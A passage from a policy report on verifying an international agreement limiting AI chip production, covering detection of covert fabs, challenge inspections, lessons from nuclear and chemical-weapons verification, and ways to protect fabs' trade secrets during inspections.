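Photoresist is more useful because it has few suppliers. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5% of the market for the type of resist that includes immersion resist, and Chinese companies supply less than 1% of immersion resist. Resist also spoils, usually within about a year, so a state could not rely on an old stockpile. But the wafers for 10,000 accelerators would need only about 24 litres, which a large fab could report as spilled or expired. A Chinese company, Nata Opto-electronic, has built a plant to make 50 tonnes of similar resist, though it has sold little. If the product became good enough, that plant could supply about 30 production lines the size of the hypothetical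 one.

Electricity use would reveal a large secret fab but perhaps not a small one. Making the 500 wafers would take about 1.4 megawatts on average. Even if clean air and cooling tripled that, the plant would draw about 4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use. Inside a declared fab, the extra power would be hidden by normal month-to-month changes.

Inspectors should use material purchases to decide where to look. For example, they would want to visit a site that bought immersion photoresist but had declared no immersion scanner.

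### Satellites, purchases and informants

**Satellite images** are best for detecting a new fab during construction, when analysts could look for deep foundations, a large electrical substation, rows of exhaust treatment units, and tanks for nitrogen and other gases. Wasil and colleagues include semiconductor plants among the targets for visual and thermal imaging, and note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check declarations and plan inspections. Once the roof is on, a fab for accelerators looks much like one for memory or car chips. A converted fab may look no different from above, and a state could build a small one inside an existing industrial hall.

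**Toolmakers' sales records** can show who is equipping a fab, which can reveal plants that a state has not declared. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of chipmaking-tool sales, found that five Chinese chipmakers under US restrictions were among each toolmaker's top customers from 2022 to 2024.

Public trade statistics are much less precise because they give totals by country and do not show which building a machine ended up in. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025 and $3.4 billion from Malaysia.

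Purchases are easy to misread. In December 2025 a Chinese ministry announced a contract for an SMEE lithography machine with "800" in its model number, which added to rumours of a 28 nm breakthrough, but the machine was a much less advanced type. A state could also buy most other machines at home, since Chinese fabs increasingly use domestic tools for etching, film coating and cleaning.

**Informants** could identify accelerators directly. An engineer on the line might know the chip's name and customer, and a mask technician might have seen the layout. Although China's new scanners are secretive national projects, much of what outsiders know about them came from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, protected reporting channels and regular interviews with staff. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of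 the penalties their information leads to. But an employee in China would risk far more than an American banker, and the state could limit each worker's knowledge to one machine. Inspectors would also need to confirm any tip, since it might be mistaken or planted.

Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation, such as satellites and intelligence operations, to show the "broad shape" of a state's computing infrastructure. These methods should reveal a new fab that makes tens of thousands of wafers a month, but inspectors would have to go inside to find five hundred accelerator wafers in a fab full of other chips.

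### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one party demand a visit to a site that another has not opened to routine inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member this right. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site. No member has ever used the right, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation and the inspection might find nothing.

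Five days' notice would give a fab time to hide its wafers but probably not its machines. A line that starts 500 wafers a month has about 1,500 in process. These fill 60 carriers, which would fit in one lorry with the masks. An immersion scanner weighs many tonnes, and technicians need weeks to dismantle, move and recalibrate it. Inspectors should therefore go to the scanners first, copy their logs and compare the laser pulse counts with the declared production. They should also look for wafers left in furnaces and storage racks. An agreement could make hiding things harder by requiring cameras at the exits as soon as inspectors request access.

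Inspectors inside a fab can tell accelerators from other chips by their masks and patterned wafers, even when the chips are made with the same scanner and materials. They can therefore learn far more from a visit than from the fab's electricity bill.

The host may still refuse access. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea after the United States showed the agency's board satellite images of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other parties can learn something from such a refusal, but they then have to decide what to do without having seen the site.

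### What nuclear inspectors missed

The original inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared plants, and Baker finds that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors visited declared buildings at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year while scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings on the same site. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon, and inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

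By Baker's count, tips from intelligence agencies, rather than inspectors' own findings, led to the investigation in three of four states. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that a fab inspectorate would also depend on national intelligence. The agencies with the most information about Chinese fabs are likely to belong to China's rivals. They may hold back evidence to protect their sources, and they can be wrong, as they were about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

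After Iraq, governments gave the IAEA wider access and more information. In the strongest version of the system, inspectors can visit undeclared sites with much less political difficulty. Baker knows of no major failure in that version, but a secret plant that was never detected would not be among the known failures.

The older programmes were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, but the same delay in finding a secret fab could have worse consequences. A plant starting 500 wafers a month would pass the detection goal of 10,000 accelerators after about three weeks of full output. If inspectors took two years to find it, the state would have about 347,000 accelerators.

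### Can a state hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because a fab capable of making them is too large and complex to build in secret, and that this will probably remain true for some years. They cite no study of secret fabs to support this.

The claim is convincing for a fab that matched TSMC's best processes, because China has no working extreme-ultraviolet production line to copy or hide. It is less convincing for the 7 nm-class chips that SMIC already makes with immersion scanners. These are not at the frontier, but 10,000 of the invented accelerators could still support a training run far above the limit in the draft treaty. A secret fab of that class would need one scanner, at least one of every other machine in the process, and engineers from SMIC or Hua Hong. Building it unnoticed would be very difficult, though probably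 not impossible for a state that controls the land, the power company and the press.

The claim depends on the difficulty of construction, so it does not cover converted fabs, which already have a building, a power supply, scanners and a legitimate reason to buy materials. TrendForce has reported on several places where advanced work could begin or expand under other names. PengXinWei, a company linked to Huawei, runs pilot lines, Dongguan Guangmao aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm, and the memory maker JHICC lets domestic toolmakers test equipment on a working line. There is no evidence that any of them is hiding accelerator production, but an agreement that covered only SMIC's most advanced fabs would give inspectors no access to these plants.

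Koopmanschap and Barten add that even when small covert fabs become feasible, they will be easier to detect than the data centres that use their chips. But the data centres could be easier to detect by their power use. The 500-wafer plant would draw perhaps 4 megawatts, while the 173,500 accelerators it made in a year would draw about 170 megawatts, assuming one kilowatt each. If the state spread the accelerators over many small sites, inspectors might find neither the fab nor the data centres.

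The suggestion to track chipmaking equipment as well as chips is the right remedy, provided it covers equipment in fabs that claim to make something else. Every plant with an immersion scanner, including memory plants, should have to declare it and accept a sealed camera where masks enter the machine. A few hundred cameras would cover the known scanners. An accelerator mask would stand out among the repetitive patterns of memory masks, and at a 28 nm fab inspectors could compare each new mask with the declared products. A state could escape this check only with a scanner that is on nobody's list, so the count of domestically made scanners has to start at the factory that builds them.

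## Protecting process secrets during inspections

Inspectors who check masks, count dies and put cameras on scanners would learn much of what a fab's competitors want to know. According to Baker, nuclear verification negotiators were also under pressure to protect state and commercial secrets and to keep their industries competitive. The INF Treaty avoided most of the problem by keeping inspectors out of the plant, but inspectors can't check a fab's masks and machines from outside.

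### What a fab would want to hide

| Secret | Who must not learn it | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes (the temperature, gas flow and time of each step) | Rival chipmakers | Nothing |
| Yield and defect density | Rivals, customers bargaining over prices, governments judging their export controls | The numbers of good and bad dies |
| Optical-correction model | Rival chipmakers | A comparison that uses the model without revealing it |
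| Customers' designs | The customers' competitors | The die size of every product, and the full layout of accelerators |
| Military orders | Foreign intelligence agencies | The same as for other orders, except the customer's name |
| Origin of machines and parts | Export-control agencies | The serial numbers of the scanners |

Process recipes are the easiest secrets to protect. They take years of trial and error to develop, but inspectors don't need to see them, because a chip's licence check works the same way whichever gas the fab used to etch the circuit. Military orders are harder to keep secret. If the agreement exempted them, the fab could claim that any accelerator wafer was military, so inspectors would have to count military accelerator wafers too.

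### Evidence of export-control violations

SMIC and Huawei also have reason to keep inspectors out because inspections could expose their suppliers. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. An inspector at SMIC would see scanners with serial numbers, upgrades bought through middlemen and spare parts still in their boxes, and one at Huawei's packaging plants might see smuggled memory. American officials could use any of these to trace a supplier, and the fab could then lose a part that it cannot make or buy elsewhere.

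Even a fab that complied with the AI agreement would have a strong motive to refuse inspectors access, because it would want to protect its process secrets. A refusal would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than it is in nuclear inspections.

The scanner account makes the conflict worse, because it requires the serial numbers that an enforcement agency would most like to have. A device that both sides trust could compare the numbers in the fabs with the supplier's list and report only the missing scanners. Exchanging hashes of the numbers would not protect them, because there are so few possible serial numbers that anyone could hash them all and look for matches.

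The United States could also offer an amnesty. It would license every machine and part in the declared fabs on the day the agreement began, and promise not to use inspection findings against the suppliers. SMIC would then have good reason to declare everything. But Congress might see this as a reward for smuggling, and the Netherlands and Japan would have to make the same promise. American officials could also still use what they learned to block future shipments.

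### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) allows the host of a challenge inspection to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. The host may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings or rooms, provided the inspectors choose which ones.

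A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the doubt another way. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use managed access to conceal a violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

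The treaty lets inspectors check vehicles leaving the site, but exempts private cars and people on foot. A fab agreement could not copy this exemption, because hundreds of wafers could leave in one car.

Since challenge inspections remain unused, practical experience comes from routine visits to commercial plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries them out, had completed 3,000 by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) escorts the inspectors. After 100 American inspections, BIS (2008) announced that there had been no reported loss of confidential business information. BIS had an interest in reporting success, and a company may never find out that someone has copied its secrets. Still, American industry had by then hosted about one inspection a month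 for eight years.

These companies also open their production records. At plants that handle the treaty's second most dangerous class of chemicals, inspectors ask for a material balance covering the three previous years and the current one. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* explains that inspectors check the summaries against selected batch records, which normally stay on site. A fab could handle its wafer records the same way.

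Sampling took longer to become routine. In the treaty's early years, the OPCW used its own approved instruments at only one industrial inspection. On other occasions, the host analysed the samples with its own equipment while inspectors watched. Regular sampling at plants in the second class began as an 18-month trial in July 2006, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), nine years after the treaty took effect. Inspectors need samples to check governance features, so negotiators of a fab agreement should settle the sampling rules before the first visit.

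The chemical record also comes from short inspections, mostly of companies with no reason to obstruct inspectors. Inspections at most commercial plants last up to 24 or 96 hours, whereas inspectors would be at a fab every day. Nobody has tested managed access with daily inspections, or with a host that was hiding a violation.

### A visit to the cleanroom

Suppose the inspectors at the gate of the hypothetical fab want to check the unfinished wafers and the machines inside. Most commercial chemical plants get 48 or 120 hours' notice of an inspection, but inspectors who live beside the fab could give two hours' notice. Staff would then have time to cover screens but not to remove a lithography scanner.

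The visit would begin with a briefing at which the fab marks sensitive areas on a map. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests routes that avoid such areas, but at a fab such a route could also bypass an undeclared machine. Inspectors should therefore follow an agreed main route and choose some side bays to inspect at random. If two of 40 bays held undeclared machines and inspectors chose eight bays per visit, they would have a 36% chance of finding at least one machine on one visit and a 90% chance over five.

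Host-state officials would accompany the inspectors. In Singapore, according to Singapore Customs, these officials act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the plant's staff. This protects secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to report a violation while an official is listening, so confidential interviews would have to take place away from the officials.

The fab would cover or switch off screens that show recipes but leave visible the carrier numbers and wafer counters that inspectors need. It should cover no more than necessary. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) warns companies that routine use of managed access makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

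A fab could use its cleanroom rules as an excuse to turn away the inspectors' instruments. Everyone in a cleanroom wears a full suit because flakes of skin and fibres ruin wafers. The lithography area has yellow light because blue or ultraviolet light would expose the coating on the wafers, and a camera flash could spoil them. To keep the fab from misusing these rules, both sides could approve a set of instruments in advance and keep it inside the cleanroom in a box with two seals.

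British officials check the OPCW's equipment against an approved list and confirm that the computers' hard drives are blank before the inspectors leave. An instrument that cannot record secrets is even safer. A camera that shows details down to 1 mm could distinguish the 2 cm dies of an accelerator wafer from smaller phone processors, but it could not show wires tens of nanometres wide. The OPCW similarly limits its chemical analysis with a "restricted" mode that does not use general libraries of chemicals.

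At British chemical plants, staff take samples while inspectors watch. Fab staff could likewise take wafers from carriers that inspectors choose. Unfinished wafers reveal more about a process than finished chips do, because they still have temporary layers that later steps remove. Inspectors should therefore examine unfinished wafers on site and then watch the fab crush them. Inspectors could take finished accelerators to an outside laboratory with less harm, since commercial firms already buy such chips and take them apart.

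A fab that refuses to open a room should have to offer an alternative the same day, such as a view from the doorway showing that there is no scanner inside. British companies may review a draft of the OPCW's report for confidential details, and a fab should have the same right. When the OPCW's inspectors lack the records or access they need, they record an "uncertainty", which is rare and attracts attention from every member state. A fab inspectorate could use the same category so it would not have to choose between accusing the fab and clearing it.

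### Information barriers

Covering a screen works only when inspectors do not need the information on it. When they do need it, an information barrier can process a secret measurement and release only an agreed answer, usually yes or no. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes such devices for nuclear weapons. A detector measures the nuclear material in a closed container, and the display shows only whether the quantity is above a threshold.

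The wafer sorter at the fab's gate could use such a barrier to hide its photographs from the inspectors, who would see only a green lamp when a wafer matched its label.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors may choose the questions. If they could pick any figure and ask whether the yield was above it, they could halve the possible range with each answer and learn the yield to within a tenth of a percentage point after ten questions. The agreement therefore has to fix the questions in advance.

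The fab would worry that the device could leak process secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or a memory that keeps the photographs. The inspectors would worry that it could give a false result, for instance because a concealed switch turns the lamp green. Both sides would want to be the last to examine the device in private, but only one can be.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around this:

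1. Both sides design the device together, from simple parts that each can inspect.
2. The host examines several identical copies until it is sure that none of them leaks.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. They examine the copies at home for hidden changes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the site before using it.

If there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take three others apart, a cheating host would do best to rig two. This would give it a 13% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and dismantle only unrigged ones. The calculation assumes that the inspectors can recognise a rigged copy and can guard the copy they use inside a building that the host controls.

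The site test should be easier with wafers than with warheads. MacArthur and colleagues note that testing a warhead detector would require kilograms of nuclear material, and that it would be hard to keep the host from knowing which test object was inside. At a fab, inspectors could mix a few wrong wafers into a carrier, shuffle them and see whether the lamp turned red.

MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed, and they concede that nobody understands well how random selection works in practice. The United Kingdom and Norway began building a simple, fairly cheap barrier together in 2007, and rehearsed managed access at mock-up facilities in Norway in December 2008, according to the UK government (2010). But they are allies, and China and the United States would find it much harder to build one together.

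Another method keeps the secret out of the result. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a test that sends neutrons through a warhead and a reference warhead into detectors. Beforehand, the host loads the detectors with a "negative" of the expected counts. If a warhead is genuine, the neutrons bring the counts to a uniform total that reveals nothing about the design. The inspector decides at the last moment which detector goes with which warhead. If the host had prepared one detector to make a fake look genuine, there would be a 50% chance that the inspector would pair it with the reference warhead and get the wrong total. Five repetitions would catch the host 97% of the time. Engineers would have to invent an equivalent test for wafers.

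### Production records and layouts

A production database contains both facts that inspectors need, such as where each wafer went, and recipes they don't need. Cryptography can separate the two. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that covers a warhead's life. Each commitment hides an entry and prevents the owner from changing it later without detection.

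A fab could keep a passport for each wafer, recording where it had been and the machine settings used. Each day the fab would give inspectors cryptographic commitments to the new entries, with a secret random number mixed into each so that nobody could guess the contents. Inspectors would pick some wafers, and the fab would reveal where those wafers had been but not the machine settings. The fab could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that all the hidden entries add up to a balanced account without revealing any of them.

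*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes a way to monitor compliance without intrusive physical inspections, but this would not work at a fab. A cryptographic proof could confirm the arithmetic in the fab's records, but it would not detect wafers the fab left out of them. Inspectors would still need their own cameras at the etching machines to find those wafers.

The two sides could build the computer that checks mask data against the approved layout the same way they build the device at the gate. They would also need to limit the length of its list of mismatches, because a rigged program could hide secrets in a long list of false ones. Twenty positions, each accurate to a nanometre and labelled with its mask, take up less than 150 bytes, far too little to hold a useful part of the model. If there were more than 20 mismatches, the fab would have to explain the first 20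 before the computer released any others.

Checking finished chips behind a barrier is further from being ready. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developing software that can match a scanned chip with the code describing its design is an open research problem.

### What the fab cannot hide

Some checks can't work if the fab withholds evidence. Inspectors have to know the size of the dies on every wafer, or the fab could pass off AI accelerators as phone processors. They have to see the layout of the security circuits and their connections to the rest of the chip. They also have to count the good and bad dies on each wafer, which reveals the yield.

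An information barrier could partly hide the yield figures by combining the losses at the fab and the packaging plant. It would show only that 40% of all dies ended up in finished accelerators, not that 45% of dies passed the wafer test and 90% of packages survived assembly. Competitors would learn less about each plant, though even the combined figure would be commercially useful to them. But inspectors could no longer tell which plant had lost the missing dies.

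A better approach would be to tell inspectors the yield and restrict how they use it. They could report to their governments only whether the accounts balanced, and publish production totals after a one-year delay. SMIC would have to accept that a few dozen foreigners knew one of its most valuable numbers. If SMIC refused, negotiators would have to settle for the looser detection goal of 100,000 accelerators.

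### Who the inspectors should be

Inspectors from a rival state have the strongest motive to find a violation, and their own government will believe them, but they are also the people the fab most wants to keep out. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams.

Using third-country inspectors would not be enough to protect SMIC's process secrets. Most people who know advanced fabs well come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States or the Netherlands, whose companies compete with SMIC or whose governments restrict sales to it. Singapore and Malaysia would be good places to recruit because they have experienced chip engineers and less direct interest in the dispute.

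An international body could employ the inspectors and bind them to secrecy. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must keep confidential information secret for five years after they leave, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Five years is too short for chips, since TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018 and Chinese companies are still trying to master that class of process. The OPCW also has a Confidentiality Commission, which can consider disputes between a member state and the organisation over leaks.

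Member states can also be the source of leaks. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an account of Russia's disputes with the OPCW, says that Russia secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on the 2018 Skripal poisoning. Russia's foreign minister then quoted the report at a news conference. A fab inspectorate should therefore keep detailed findings at the plant and send member states only the conclusions.

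Dividing the work between American and international inspectors seems best. The Americans could watch the gate at SMIC, as their predecessors did at Votkinsk, and help build the information barriers. Staff of an international body, recruited from countries that both sides accept, would enter the cleanroom and see the process secrets. The United States would have to rely on these inspectors for part of the evidence, but it could test the devices they used.

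### The same access in the United States and Taiwan

China would probably demand equal access to American fabs. MacArthur and colleagues see reciprocity as a restraint, because a host that obstructs inspectors can expect the same treatment when its turn to inspect comes. At fabs, however, the two sides would risk exposing different secrets. Chinese inspectors could learn how to make better chips, while American inspectors could learn where SMIC gets its machines.

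The United States admits international inspectors to commercial chemical plants, and if a company refuses consent, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seeks a warrant. But a 1998 law lets the president deny any chemical inspection that may threaten national security, and a similar exception in a chip agreement could cover most advanced American fabs. Intel, for example, received a federal award in 2024 to expand production of chips for the military. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a Chinese inspector might need a licence to enter the cleanroom. BIS administers those rules and protects companies' secrets during chemical inspections, so it would be an experienced host for inspectors at American fabs. But it also enforces the restrictions on SMIC, so it should have no part in inspections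 in China.

Taiwan would be harder to include, and an agreement that left out TSMC would miss most of the world's advanced accelerators. TSMC's customers rely on it to keep their designs secret from one another. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for supply-chain data in 2021, TSMC replied but withheld information about individual customers. Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit inspectors from Beijing, which claims the island, and Beijing would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member. A similar arrangement could get around Beijing's objection by letting an international body into TSMC's fabs without Taiwan signing the treaty.

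Scher and Thiergart expect that access for inspectors will be politically difficult, but less so if only a few governments have to agree. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles. China, the United States and Taiwan could begin with one packaging plant each, and test the information barriers on wafers from an older process whose secrets have lost most of their value.
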